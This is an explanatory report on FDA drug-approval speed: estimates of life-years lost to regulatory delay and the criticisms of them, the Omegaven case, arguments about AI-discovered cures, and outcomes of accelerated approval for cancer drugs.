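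The 1992 user-fee law is the closest precedent for AI outputs that are waiting for someone to read them, such as a proof in ordinary prose or an analysis in a drug application. Paying for more qualified readers shortens the queue without lowering the standard, and the evidence on the 1992 law suggests that its benefits probably outweighed its harms. The generic-drug fees of 2012 show that money alone may not be enough. Neither law shortened human trials, which account for most of the wait for an AI-designed drug.

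### The changes of 2025 and 2026

To separate the effect of review speed from the effect of drug type, a study needs something that speeds up some reviews for reasons unrelated to the drugs. A lottery would be ideal, and the next best would be a sudden staffing change that affects some groups of reviewers more than others. Three recent changes at the FDA come close to this, to different degrees.

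In June 2025 the FDA announced national priority vouchers, promising recipients a decision in one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. This cuts review time far more than the 1992 change did, so any effect on safety should be easier to see. But the FDA chooses recipients for reasons such as meeting an urgent health need or moving production to the US, so comparing their drugs with others will have the same problem as Olson's comparison. The FDA could solve this by drawing lots if more companies qualified than it could handle.

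In February 2026 the FDA switched its default requirement from two main trials to one. This speeds up review, but it also loosens the standard of proof, which the 1962 law had tightened. The agency had already approved many drugs after one trial, so comparing all drugs before and after the change would understate its effect. Drugs for common diseases would show the effect more clearly, because companies would previously have run two trials of them. If a company or university later runs a second trial of some of these drugs, the share that fail will give a direct estimate of how many false approvals the old rule prevented.

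Staff losses may provide the cleanest evidence. In March 2025 the US health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. It said the cuts would not affect drug reviewers, but reviewers depend on colleagues who handle policy, records and meetings. If some review divisions lost many more people than others, researchers could compare similar drugs across divisions, before and after the cuts. This would take years, because Frank and colleagues had to follow drugs for up to 16 years to count the warnings and withdrawals.

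## Estimates of deaths caused by delay, and the criticisms of them

A change in drug law affects hundreds of drugs at once, which makes it hard to say how many people any one delay killed. Most modern estimates instead start with a drug that works. They multiply the number of patients who could have used it each year by the extra life it gives each patient and the number of years it could have come sooner. The results range from under 2,000 life-years for five cancer drugs in Canada to 102 million deaths worldwide since 1962. Critics dispute the numbers used in these calculations, though the multiplication is usually correct.

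### One year sooner for a cancer drug

The most detailed estimate comes from a group consisting mostly of cancer specialists. Stewart, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies*, took 27 uses of cancer drugs that had lengthened survival in phase III trials and won US approval. For each use, they multiplied the gain in median survival by the number of people who die of that cancer each year. This gives the life-years at stake in each year of delay, because a drug that arrives a year sooner reaches one more year's worth of patients. Here are four of the 27:

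| Drug and cancer | Gain in median survival | Deaths per year worldwide | Life-years gained per year of speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vemurafenib, one type of melanoma | 0.33 years | 23,000 | 7,590 |
| Bortezomib, myeloma | 1.11 years | 72,000 | 79,920 |
| Regorafenib, bowel cancer | 0.12 years | 693,900 | 83,268 |
| Bevacizumab, bowel cancer | 0.39 years | 693,900 | 270,621 |

Bortezomib came in the middle of the 27, so its 79,920 life-years became the headline figure. Regorafenib adds only about six weeks of life, but its figure is slightly higher than bortezomib's because nearly ten times as many people die of bowel cancer as of myeloma.

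Stewart and colleagues then multiplied each figure by the time from patent application to approval, a median of 12 years. The median loss was about 1 million life-years per use, and the total for all 27 uses was 31.5 million. They estimate that patients would have gained more than 19 million life-years if each drug had taken five years instead.

The totals count many patients more than once. Four of the drugs treat prostate cancer, and the totals apply each drug's benefit to the same 307,500 deaths a year, as if every patient could take all four and live 1.34 years longer. If each patient gained only from the best drug listed for their cancer, the total for one year of speed-up would fall from 2.5 million life-years to about 1.4 million. That correction is too large, because the benefits of some drugs do add together. Pertuzumab, for example, was shown to work in patients who were also taking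 trastuzumab, another drug on the list.

### 282,000 life-years against 16

After the Covid-19 pandemic, the magazine *Reason* repeated an older claim by some of the same researchers. In a passage that Science-Based Medicine quotes, it put the loss from approving a lung cancer drug five years late at 282,000 life-years, even if the drug cured only 1% of patients, and the gain from tighter trial rules at 16 life-years. The source appears to be *Equipoise Lost*, a 2010 paper in the *Journal of Clinical Oncology* by David Stewart, Simon Whitney and Razelle Kurzrock.

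The estimate for the hypothetical lung cancer drug can be roughly reconstructed. It is 282,000 life-years over five years, or 56,400 a year. The 2018 study puts worldwide deaths from the most common form of lung cancer at about 1.35 million a year. Curing 1% of those patients would save about 13,500 people a year. To match the estimate, each would need to gain about four years of life, which is modest for a cure. If only North American deaths were counted, each would need to gain 37 years, which is impossible for a disease that mostly affects older people. The estimate therefore almost certainly covers the whole world.

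The 16 life-years seem to cover only the volunteers in clinical trials. Stewart and colleagues cite the 2010 paper for the cost of protecting trial participants, which they put in the millions of dollars per life-year. A summary in *Regulatory problems in cancer research* (srconstantin, 2015) gives $2.7 million. By comparison, a price of $50,000 to $250,000 per life-year is usually considered reasonable for a new drug.

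The comparison is therefore between every lung cancer patient in the world and a small group of volunteers. It leaves out the patients whom trials later protect by keeping useless and toxic drugs off the market. This makes it a poor argument against the trials themselves, though it is a fair one against a rule that adds months of paperwork and protects hardly any volunteers, because delaying even one good drug could do more harm than the rule prevents.

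A surgeon writing for Science-Based Medicine criticised the claim as a thought experiment because nobody has shown that anything like the modelled delay happened. That is true, but any estimate of what would have happened otherwise needs a model. The surgeon also pointed out that regulators already accept more risk in trials for deadly diseases, which is why companies can test toxic chemotherapy.

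Other versions of the ratio are even less reliable. OncLive's *Overregulation Delays Access to Life-Prolonging Medications, Increases Costs* describes a 2015 version of Stewart's estimate, in which just over 3 million life-years are lost per drug during 12 years of development. It says that added safety measures saved fewer than 700 life-years per drug, and that about 50,000 life-years were lost to delay for each one saved. But 3 million divided by 700 is about 4,300. The ratio would be 50,000 only if the safety measures saved about 60 life-years per drug.

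In *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, Pearce (2026) writes that thousands of people die for every life saved by keeping bad drugs off the market, but gives no calculation. Two of the works Pearce cites in support do not count lives lost to delay. Peltzman's 1973 study measured the losses in dollars, and the other's lenient threshold for pancreatic cancer drugs depends on assuming that half of all candidate drugs are effective.

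### Late access in Europe and Latin America

Studies of late access have an advantage over Stewart's because they measure delay from when a regulator somewhere has already judged that the drug works. *Unequal Access to Newly Registered Cancer Drugs Leads to Potential Loss* (Uyl-de Groot, Heine and colleagues, 2020) tracks 12 cancer drugs across 28 European countries. Companies mostly applied to the US and European regulators at about the same time, but European approval came an average of 242 days after US approval.

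For two of the drugs, they estimated the life-years lost. About 15,000 Europeans with melanoma could have taken ipilimumab in the year after its approval, but judging by sales figures, 11,184 of them did not. They would have gained 3.7 months each on average, so 3,448 life-years were lost. The same calculation for abiraterone, a prostate cancer drug, gives 18,152 life-years lost, based on 55,853 untreated men who would have gained an average of 3.9 months each. Europe's later approval of the two drugs adds about 8,600 life-years, which brings the total to just over 30,000.

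Slow regulators therefore account for less than a third of the loss. The rest came after approval, while governments negotiated prices and decided whether to pay, and before doctors started prescribing. The study uses real sales figures rather than guesses about how many people took the drugs, but it assumes that 80% of dying patients were fit enough for them. It also counts every untreated patient as a loss, including any who declined the drug.

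A study of five cancer drugs by Canada's Fraser Institute made the more cautious assumption that only 25% of patients would respond. On that assumption, just over 5,000 people lost a total of 1,696 years of life because of late approval and late public funding, or about four months each. *Life years lost due to regulatory and reimbursement delays*, which covers England, Scotland and France, measures delay from the date a journal published the main trial. That is a sensible starting point because the evidence was by then available to everyone.

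The Latin American estimate is much weaker. *Clinical and economic impact of the availability of innovative therapies* (Cardona, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) estimated that late approval of lung cancer drugs caused 8,694 avoidable deaths among men in five countries between 2006 and 2021, or about 2% of lung cancer deaths among men there. The estimate's range is about 3,500 to 13,600.

Instead of using trial results, they fitted an equation for each country and age group that related the death rate each year to the number of approved treatments, adjusting only for how many men developed the disease. Over those 16 years the number of treatments rose and the death rate fell. The drugs' estimated effect will therefore include the effect of almost anything else that improved steadily, such as better surgery or earlier diagnosis. The equation also relates deaths in a given year to approvals by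 that year, although in Mexico and Chile insurers and public systems can take more than 1,000 days after approval to start widely paying for a drug.

The study then converts the deaths into 114,477 years of life lost, about 13 for each man. This assumes that a man with advanced lung cancer who gets a new drug would live out a normal lifespan. The lung cancer drugs on Stewart's list extend life by two or three months. At three months each, the same 8,694 men would have lost about 2,200 years. Some newer drugs work far better in patients whose tumours have the right mutation, but even at two years each, the total would be about 17,000 years.

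### 102 million deaths

The largest estimate in circulation, from an online calculation, is 102 million deaths between 1962 and 2024, with a range of 37 million to 214 million. It counts people who died of a disease while a drug for it was in the "efficacy lag," the 8.2 years between passing its first safety tests and receiving FDA approval.

The 102 million figure rests on two assumptions: that modern drugs now prevent about 12.4 million deaths a year (102 million divided by 8.2), and that this benefit could have arrived 8.2 years earlier. The first is debatable but not absurd. The second requires doctors to have known after phase I which drugs worked. At that stage a drug has typically been through one small trial, and by the pass rates given earlier, fewer than one in ten will get through the next two phases.

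The same calculation adds 416 million future deaths on the grounds that the 1962 law postponed the end of disease by 8.2 years. That is about 51 million deaths a year, close to the number of people who now die of disease worldwide. The calculation assumes that medicine will eventually prevent nearly all of those deaths, and that when it does so depends only on how soon each drug goes on sale. But researchers also learn from those 8.2 years of testing which ideas to build on, so progress could just as well have been slower without it.

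### The $10 trillion estimate

The most prominent estimate of 2026 is in dollars. Tomas Philipson, an economist who also worked on the 2005 study of the user-fee law, wrote *The Multi-Trillion Dollar Opportunity in Reforming the FDA* for the free-market group Unleash Prosperity. To explain the calculation, Philipson (2026), in *The FDA’s New Leaders Can Unleash Innovation*, gives the example of someone who would pay $100 to brush their teeth for a year but pays only $5 for the toothbrush, and so gets a benefit about 20 times the price. Philipson puts the multiple for medical products at around 15. Americans spent about $676 billion on drugs and medical devices in 2024, so the estimated value of having every product one year sooner is 15 times that, or $10.1 trillion.

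Press accounts give several different totals:

| Account | Estimated value | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News' *New paper urges Warp Speed-style overhaul to get lifesaving medicines to patients* | More than $10 trillion | One year |
| Unleash Prosperity's *Trump Can Win the Race To Cure Deadly Diseases* (2026) | $10 trillion to $49 trillion | One to six years |
| Hogberg (2026), in *The Trump Administration’s Best Healthcare Idea Isn’t the One Getting Attention* | $4 trillion to $61 trillion | One to six years, for consumers and producers combined |

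Hogberg's upper figure of $61 trillion is probably six years at the full $10.1 trillion a year, and the $49 trillion is probably the same six years with later gains discounted. The $4 trillion would fit a multiple of about 6 instead of 15.

The accounts also disagree about which stage the proposal would shorten. Fox Business' *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long* describes it as cutting a year from the FDA's "review process". But the FDA's median review already takes less than a year, so nobody could cut six years from it. Philipson told Fox News Digital that effectiveness trials take up most of the decade. The proposal would therefore mainly shorten those trials or move some of them to after a drug goes on sale.

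A bigger problem is that the $676 billion includes products that have been on sale for decades, and no reform can make those available sooner. Suppose each year's new products add 5% of the total value. Bringing one year's products forward by a year would then gain about $500 billion, and it would take 20 years of new products to reach $10 trillion.

The multiple of 15 is also an average, and drugs vary widely around it. In an earlier paper for the Manhattan Institute, Philipson and Eric Sun valued a year's earlier access to rituximab for lymphoma at $310 million. By their figures, a year's earlier access to the drug combination that made HIV manageable was worth about $20 billion. They acknowledged choosing their examples as success stories. A new drug only slightly better than an old one would be worth far less than 15 times its price, because patients already get most of the benefit from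 the old one.

Dollar figures also don't show the assumed value of a year of life. *The Economic Value of Eliminating Cancer* (Philipson, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) values 380 million life-years at $197 trillion, or about $518,000 each. The 2005 study by Philipson and colleagues used $100,000. At $518,000 per life-year, $10 trillion to $49 trillion is equivalent to 19 million to 95 million life-years. In *Hooray FDA to Speed Up New Drugs*, Unleash Prosperity says the report found that faster approval could save "hundreds of millions" of years of life, which would be consistent with those dollar figures only if each life-year were valued at much less. The group credits the report with helping to launch a new FDA policy.

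### Years of testing counted as waiting

The most common criticism of these estimates is that they count the years spent producing evidence as time spent waiting for a regulator's decision. Stewart and colleagues agree that the two are different. In 18 of their 27 cases, the FDA approved the drug before a journal had published the phase III results. They blame the delay on the length of the trials and laboratory work, and stress that hospitals, companies and ethics boards share the responsibility.

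The study sometimes counts years when a drug was already on sale as delay. It counts 19 years of delay for bevacizumab in cervical cancer, from 1995 to August 2014, but the FDA had approved the drug for bowel cancer in February 2004. For more than half of that time, doctors could legally have prescribed it for cervical cancer but had no good evidence that they should. The missing evidence caused the delay, and only a trial could have supplied it. The same is true of bortezomib, which went on sale in 2003 for myeloma that had come back after treatment, five years before the approval date used in the study.

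The defenders' best reply is that much of the delay produces no evidence. According to Stewart and colleagues, a trial by one of the publicly funded US cancer research networks has taken 370 to 500 separate steps and a median of 26 months to go from first idea to opening, and nobody learns anything about the drug in that time. They propose that once an accredited ethics board has approved a trial, a doctor anywhere with a suitable patient should be able to join it at once. This would shorten the wait without weakening the evidence, so the criticism does not apply to it.

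### Patients who would not have got the drug

For the headline figure, Stewart assumes that every dying patient gets the new drug as soon as it goes on sale. But Stewart also notes that in Ontario, where the government pays, only 24% of patients with advanced lung cancer of the most common type receive approved drugs for it. In Europe, only about a quarter of eligible melanoma patients got ipilimumab in its first year. Many people are too ill for treatment, live in countries that can't afford it, or decide against it.

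Stewart and colleagues reply that cutting development to five years would have saved 1.9 million life-years even if only 10% of patients had received the drugs. They add that long trials raise prices, because investors have to recover more money in fewer years of patent protection. Some patients who go untreated because of the price may therefore also be victims of delay.

### Small benefits and postponed deaths

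Most new drugs do much less good than the ones in these estimates. Donald Light and Joel Lexchin, two long-standing critics of the drug industry, wrote in the *BMJ* in 2012 that independent reviews had found few or no advantages for patients in about 85% to 90% of new drugs. Multiplying a successful drug's benefit by the number of approvals would therefore overstate the total benefit. The estimate for a single good drug can still be right, since a trial measures the gain over whatever treatment the other patients received.

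Members of a cancer research coalition calculated that patients would have gained 284,000 years of life if other countries had approved one drug at the same time as the FDA (Medical Xpress, 2022). They then reasoned that if all countries authorised the FDA's new cancer drugs, about seven a year, cancer deaths would fall by 10% to 20%, or about 1.5 million a year. If Light and Lexchin are right, only about one of those seven drugs would be a clear advance.

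Even if all seven were as good as the first, they would add about 2 million life-years, or 16 months for each of the 1.5 million people. Those people would still die of cancer, but later, so describing the gain as lives saved makes it sound like a cure. If a drug gives every patient four more months, deaths fall for about four months and then return to roughly their old level.

Defenders can fairly answer that small gains add up. Patients often take several drugs one after another, and a drug that is no better on average may help someone who can't tolerate the alternatives. Median survival can also understate the benefit. If a drug keeps one patient in five alive for ten years but does nothing for the rest, the median may hardly move. Trials often let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which makes the measured gain smaller than the real one.

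### Drugs that failed

All these estimates count only drugs that turned out to work. Whether that is a mistake depends on the reform. If the reform only makes the same trials faster, ineffective drugs will still fail them, so counting only the successes is correct. Stewart and colleagues take this position, saying that they do not want to lower approval standards and that faster trials would expose bad drugs sooner and free patients to join better studies.

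An estimate of the benefit of releasing drugs before the trials must also count the drugs that fail. If myeloma patients could have bought any drug that had entered phase I, and had split evenly among those drugs, about 6% would have picked one that works. If it worked as well as bortezomib, the average gain across all patients would be 24 days of life. That gain would disappear if the other drugs shortened life by an average of 26 days, through side effects or by replacing a better treatment.

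If patients waited until phase III, when the chance of success is 25%, the average gain would be more than three months, and the drugs that failed would have to shorten life by more than four months to cancel it. This supports earlier access after promising phase II results, at least for cancers with no good treatment, but gives little support to selling drugs straight after phase I.

The estimates also leave out drugs that companies never developed because the trials would have taken too long. Econlib describes an attempt to measure this loss. Trials in blood cancers can often use surrogate endpoints, while trials in other cancers usually have to wait to see how long patients live, so companies do less research on those cancers. The estimated loss from these longer waits is 890,000 life-years for US patients diagnosed in 2003 alone. The omission is serious and makes the estimates of deaths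 from delay lower, but the life-years figure relies on predicting the value of drugs that do not exist.

### The cancer estimate with corrections

The table applies some of these criticisms to bortezomib. The 24% treatment rate comes from Ontario and is probably too low for myeloma in rich countries and too high for many poor ones. The last three rows also assume, purely for illustration, that ordinary patients gain half as much as trial volunteers, who tend to be younger and fitter.

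| What is counted | Life-years |
|---|---|
| All 13.1 years from patent to approval, every patient treated (published) | 1,046,952 |
| One year sooner, every patient treated (published) | 79,920 |
| One year sooner, 24% treated | 19,200 |
| One year sooner, 24% treated, half the benefit | 9,600 |
| 13 months saved in setting up trials, same corrections | 10,400 |
| The whole of a typical 11.7-month FDA review, same corrections | 9,400 |

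Two corrections reduce the yearly figure by almost 90%. A regulator could have saved more than 9,000 life-years by approving the drug overnight. That is less than 1% of the million life-years in the first row, but it comes from one use of one drug, so delay still matters. Setting up trials 13 months faster would save slightly more life-years than abolishing the review.

Accelerated approval offers a rough check on the scale of these estimates. BioCentury's *Quantifying impact of accelerated approval on life extension* (2024) reports a study's estimate that accelerated approval gained cancer patients more than 260,000 life-years between 2006 and 2022. Stewart's uncorrected total for North America is 240,000 life-years for bringing 27 uses forward by one year. The two figures cover different drugs, and BioCentury thinks the 260,000 is almost certainly too low. But if a one-year speed-up gained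 as much as Stewart's total, 17 years of accelerated approval would probably have gained far more than 260,000.

### The fish-oil dispute

People who agree about the drug and the dates may still disagree about who caused the delay. Some babies have too little working intestine to digest food and depend on liquid nutrition through a vein. The fat in the standard US mixture came from soybeans, and many of these babies developed liver disease, which killed some of them. Doctors at Boston Children's Hospital tried Omegaven, a fish-oil product already on sale in Europe, and in 2006 reported that two infants had recovered. The FDA approved it in July 2018.

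In 2021 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander cited the Omegaven case on the blog Astral Codex Ten as an example of the FDA letting children die. The journalist Kevin Drum replied that the agency had for years given doctors special permission to use Omegaven, and that its manufacturer had not applied for approval until late. Alexander conceded some of the details but not the main point. He argued that the company delayed applying because approval cost too much for such a small market, and that special permission was no substitute for a product any hospital could buy.

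The delay was 12 years if measured from the first published cases, but much shorter if measured from the company's application. Both measures are valid. Faster reviewers would have shortened only the delay after the application, while a rule that let US hospitals use products already approved in Europe might have eliminated most of the 12 years. Drum is right that the FDA did not leave an application waiting for a decade, but a system can still cause a delay without anyone in it being slow, as Alexander argues.

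The number of deaths is uncertain too. Some babies received Omegaven during those 12 years, and an estimate would have to leave them out. The early studies mostly compared treated babies with earlier patients, whose care may have differed in other ways. When the FDA approved Omegaven for babies who already had the liver disease, the label stated that nobody had shown it could prevent the disease. An estimate that assumed Omegaven would have saved every baby who died on the soybean mixture would be much too high.

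### Cures from AI

The same multiplication appears in arguments about AI, with much larger numbers. In *The costs of caution* (2023), the journalist Kelsey Piper argued that anyone who expects a cure for cancer by 2200 should think it could come within years of the arrival of AI systems that can do the work of human researchers. If so, slowing AI down would mean that people die of diseases it would have cured. Piper takes the dangers of AI seriously and does not conclude that it should be developed as fast as possible, but wants people who favour caution to count these deaths.

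Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

The criticism about small benefits mostly does not apply to cures, which by definition have large benefits. Philipson and Zhang's team estimate that ending cancer deaths in the US would save 380 million life-years over 35 years, or about 11 million a year. Each person saved would gain about 12 years of life, far more than any drug on Stewart's list provides.

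The criticism about years of testing applies in full. The median drug takes 8.3 years from first human trial to approval. If AI designed a perfect cancer drug tomorrow and nothing else changed, most patients would wait until about 2035. Achieving the predicted 50 years' progress in 5 to 10 would therefore require much faster trials as well as faster discovery.

Amodei anticipates this objection and answers that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. He is partly right, because the number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with four times the usual effect needs a sixteenth as many. But a small trial will miss rare side effects, and no trial can show in six months that a drug prevents a disease that takes ten years to develop. The argument is strongest for treating people who are already very ill and weakest for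 preventing slow diseases such as Alzheimer's.

Piper and Amodei also have to assume that AI will find the cures and that patients will get them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a year's pause in AI research has a 20% chance of delaying a cure for cancer by a full year, and that half of patients would get the cure. The expected loss in the US is then about 1.1 million life-years, which is a tenth of the uncorrected figure but still larger than any plausible loss from a year's delay to an ordinary drug. The calculation leaves out any harm that the extra year might prevent, just as Stewart's leaves out the drugs that failed.

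A pause in AI research also differs from a slow review of what AI produces. The title of Primack and Rychlewski (2026) states their conclusion: *AI is not yet driving drug development*. If AI does start producing good drug candidates faster than trial sites can test them, another year of AI research will mostly lengthen the queue for trials. A pause would then delay few cures, while shortening the trials by a year would bring forward every working drug already in the queue.

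## Follow-up of drugs approved early on partial evidence

Most estimates of deaths from delay start with a drug that turned out to work, but a regulator who releases drugs early doesn't know which ones will. Accelerated approval is the closest thing to a test of early release. The FDA's drug centre had granted 333 accelerated approvals by June 2025, according to its *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025). Most were for cancer drugs, and researchers have since followed up enough of them to show how often the drugs turned out to work.

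### How accelerated approval works

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992 in response to the AIDS crisis. People with HIV were dying while companies ran the long trials that the 1962 law required. A trial could show within months that a drug raised patients' immune cell counts, but it took years to show that the drug helped them live longer. The new rules let the agency approve a drug for a serious disease with few good treatments if the drug changed a surrogate endpoint, such as immune cell count, that was "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit.

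The company and the FDA agree on a date by which the confirmatory trial must finish. The label warns doctors that continued approval may depend on the result. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If it fails, the company can give up the approval, or the FDA can withdraw it after a hearing. The FDA's *Project Confirm* describes "dangling" approvals, where the trial does not confirm a benefit but the drug stays on sale.

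For cancer drugs, the usual surrogate is the share of patients whose tumours shrink. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined the trials behind 102 early approvals that the FDA later converted to full approval. The median trial had 143 patients, and 69% had no comparison group. Because tumours rarely shrink on their own, even a small trial with no comparison group can show that a drug attacks the cancer. But it can't show that patients live longer, partly because tumour shrinkage doesn't measure the harm from side effects.

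The FDA gave Avastin accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because the drug slowed tumour growth. Later trials found no gain in survival, partly because more patients died from the treatment. The FDA moved to withdraw the approval in late 2010, but the manufacturer appealed, and the withdrawal took effect a year later.

Government inspectors found that by 2022, confirmatory trials had missed their original completion dates for 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished trials. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA require a company to have a confirmatory trial under way before approval, and gave the agency a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs. The FDA now expects a trial to have a realistic completion date, to be making progress towards it, and to have started enrolling patients, according to *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and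 Emond, 2026).

It is easier to enrol patients in a confirmatory trial before the drug goes on sale. Tibau and colleagues found that drugs took a median of 2.8 years to win full approval if the confirmatory trial was already running at early approval, and 5.6 years if it wasn't. Some of that gap exists because the trials already running had a head start. Companies may also start confirmatory trials sooner when they expect them to succeed.

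### Full approval, benefit to patients and longer life

A drug can win full approval without anyone showing that it helps patients, and it can help patients without extending their lives. People often confuse these outcomes when they argue about accelerated approval.

In 2018 FDA oncologists reviewed 93 cancer approvals granted between 1992 and 2017. Confirmatory trials had verified a benefit for 51 of them, 37 were still awaiting results, and five had ended in withdrawal. The reviewers took the low failure rate as evidence that the system worked, but that rate could rise as the remaining trials finished.

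Bishal Gyawali and colleagues at Brigham and Women's Hospital and Queen's University then examined what "verified" meant. According to a summary in Science-Based Medicine, only 20% of the 93 approvals had led to a trial showing that patients lived longer. Another 20% had led to a successful second trial that used the same surrogate as the first, and 21% to one that used a different surrogate. A second trial in which tumours shrink is good evidence that the drug shrinks tumours, but it doesn't show whether patients live longer.

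*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) covers only accelerated approvals with more than five years of follow-up. Of the 46 granted between 2013 and 2017, the FDA had converted 29 (63%) to full approval, companies or the agency had withdrawn ten, and seven were undecided. According to RAPS (2024), a professional society for regulatory specialists, 14 of the 29 converted drugs lengthened life, six improved only its quality, and nine had done neither. So 43% of the 46 helped patients in one of those two ways, and 30% extended life.

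*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025), the newest large study, covers 90 approvals from 2012 to 2020.

| Study | Cancer approvals | Benefit verified or fully approved | Withdrawn | Shown to extend life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gyawali and colleagues | 93, from 1992 to 2017 | 62% | 5% | 20% |
| Liu and colleagues | 46, from 2013 to 2017 | 63% | 22% | 30% |
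| Tibau and colleagues | 166, from 1992 to 2022 | 61% | 18% | 20% |
| Naci and colleagues | 90, from 2012 to 2020 | 57% | 18% | 30% |

The last column is a minimum, because it counts every drug without a clear answer as a failure. Naci and colleagues found that, of 90 drugs, 27 extended life in randomised trials, 30 did not, and 33 had an unknown effect. Among the drugs with an answer, 47% extended life. Depending on the other 33, the share of all 90 that extend life could be anywhere from 30% to 67%.

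BioCentury's *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice* argues that confirmatory trials often shouldn't have to show longer survival. This is partly right. Companies often run the second trial in patients at an earlier stage of the disease, because sicker patients can already get the drug. Earlier-stage patients live longer, so a difference in survival takes more time to appear. According to AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), 63% of the conversions between 2013 and 2023 were for a different, usually broader, use than the original. But if the second trial tests the drug in different patients, the FDA may never learn whether the drug helped the patients in the original approval.

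The FDA could have predicted only roughly from the early results which drugs would later win full approval. The median share of patients whose tumours shrank was 38% for drugs that did and 24% for withdrawn drugs approved on trials without a comparison group, according to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*. The middle half of the first group ranged from 24% to 55% and that of the second from 15% to 47%, so the two groups overlapped heavily.

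Drugs for diseases other than cancer have a better record. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* followed 57 approvals from 1992 to 2018 and found that about three-quarters received full approval. One in five confirmatory trials failed to meet the FDA's requirements, but the agency withdrew only one approval for lack of evidence that the drug worked, a withdrawal that took 136 months.

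### Life-years gained by early access

Counting drugs gives the same weight to one that reaches a thousand patients and one that reaches fifty thousand. *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* (2024), a commentary from the National Pharmaceutical Council, an industry group, argues for counting patients instead. It adds that a drug that fails to beat the existing treatment may still be useful, since the existing treatment may work.

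The commentary relies on the model that produced the figure of more than 260,000 life-years cited earlier (263,000, with a range of 148,000 to 368,000). Johnson & Johnson funded the model and describes it in *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology*. A third estimate, by To, Kowal and colleagues (2026) in *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway*, uses the medical records of ordinary patients instead of trial results.

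| Estimate | Patients | Life-years gained | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model funded by Johnson & Johnson | 911,000 | 263,000 | 3.5 months |
| Naci and colleagues, Medicare patients only | 178,708 | 76,164 | 5.1 months |
| To and colleagues | 118,107 | 50,848 | 5.2 months |

Naci and colleagues criticize accelerated approval, yet they estimate a larger average survival gain than the industry-funded study does. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether the gain was worth the money and the uncertainty than about whether early access lengthened lives on average. Medicare, the US public insurer for people over 65, spent an extra $20.1 billion on the drugs in Naci's study, or about $263,000 per life-year gained.

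The benefit was very uneven across approvals. Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68% of the life-years in Naci's study. Defenders of early approval therefore have a good argument that a stricter regulator would have lost most of the benefit by holding up those three drugs. But only 45% of the patients took a drug that trials have shown to extend life, and four of the approvals probably shortened patients' lives. Because so much of the benefit came from three approvals, a few favourable assumptions can also change the total a lot. For example, when the records didn't show which of several similar melanoma uses a patient had received a drug for, Naci and colleagues assigned the patient to the use with the biggest gain.

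The medical-records study is less reliable because patients who get a new drug may be fitter than those who don't, and statistical adjustment can't remove differences that nobody recorded. To and colleagues credit palbociclib, a breast cancer drug, with 7.3 extra months of life and about 9,200 life-years, but a large randomised trial of the same drug, PALOMA-2, found no significant gain in survival. Three of the four withdrawn drugs in To and colleagues' sample also looked beneficial on at least one measure. Most of the study's authors work for Genentech, which makes several of the drugs.

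All these estimates also depend on when patients would otherwise have got the drugs. The FDA says accelerated approval has made cancer drugs available a median of 3.1 years sooner. That is the time from early approval to verification, which the agency's Gautam Mehta told The Cancer Letter (2022) has ranged from half a year to more than 17 years. But the confirmatory trials might have enrolled patients faster if the drugs had stayed off the market. Naci and colleagues put the median length of such a trial at 17 months. If the drugs would have arrived after 17 months without early approval, more than half of the 3.1 years was not a real saving.

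### Good drugs pass sooner

Drugs that extend life tend to win full approval quickly, in a median of 2.2 years in Tibau's sample, compared with 3.7 years for the others. This helps patients who want a proven drug, but it also makes the period of uncertain access shortest for the best drugs. In Naci's study, breast cancer drugs that lengthened life spent an average of 16 months under accelerated approval, compared with 36 months for those that didn't. About 31,000 Medicare patients took the breast cancer drugs while they were under accelerated approval and gained an average of 19 days each.

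A made-up example shows how much the timing of follow-up matters. Suppose a regulator releases ten drugs early, and 1,000 patients a year take each one. Four of the drugs add six months to each patient's life. The other six shorten it by a month, because of side effects or because patients miss a better treatment. After two years, trials could show which drugs lengthen life and which shorten it.

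| When the six bad drugs leave the market | Life-years gained | Life-years lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| After two years | 4,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 gained |
| After eight years | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| After twelve years | 4,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 lost |

The gain from early release stops growing after two years, when the good drugs would have reached patients anyway, but the loss continues until the regulator withdraws the bad ones. In this example, early release is better than waiting only if the regulator does so within eight years. Withdrawn cancer drugs whose early trials had no comparison group stayed approved for an average of 5.0 years, and one stayed approved for 10.1 years.

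Withdrawals became much more common after 2021. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six for cancer drugs between 1999 and 2021, and 25 since. The pace then dropped. The FDA's removal of one use of the cancer drug Xpovio in April 2026 was the first such withdrawal since 2024, according to BioCentury's *FDA's April approvals include slimmer label for Xpovio, two NMEs* (2026). Meanwhile, 18 of 67 unverified cancer drugs had passed the deadline for their confirmatory trials.

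### Keytruda, Makena and Aduhelm

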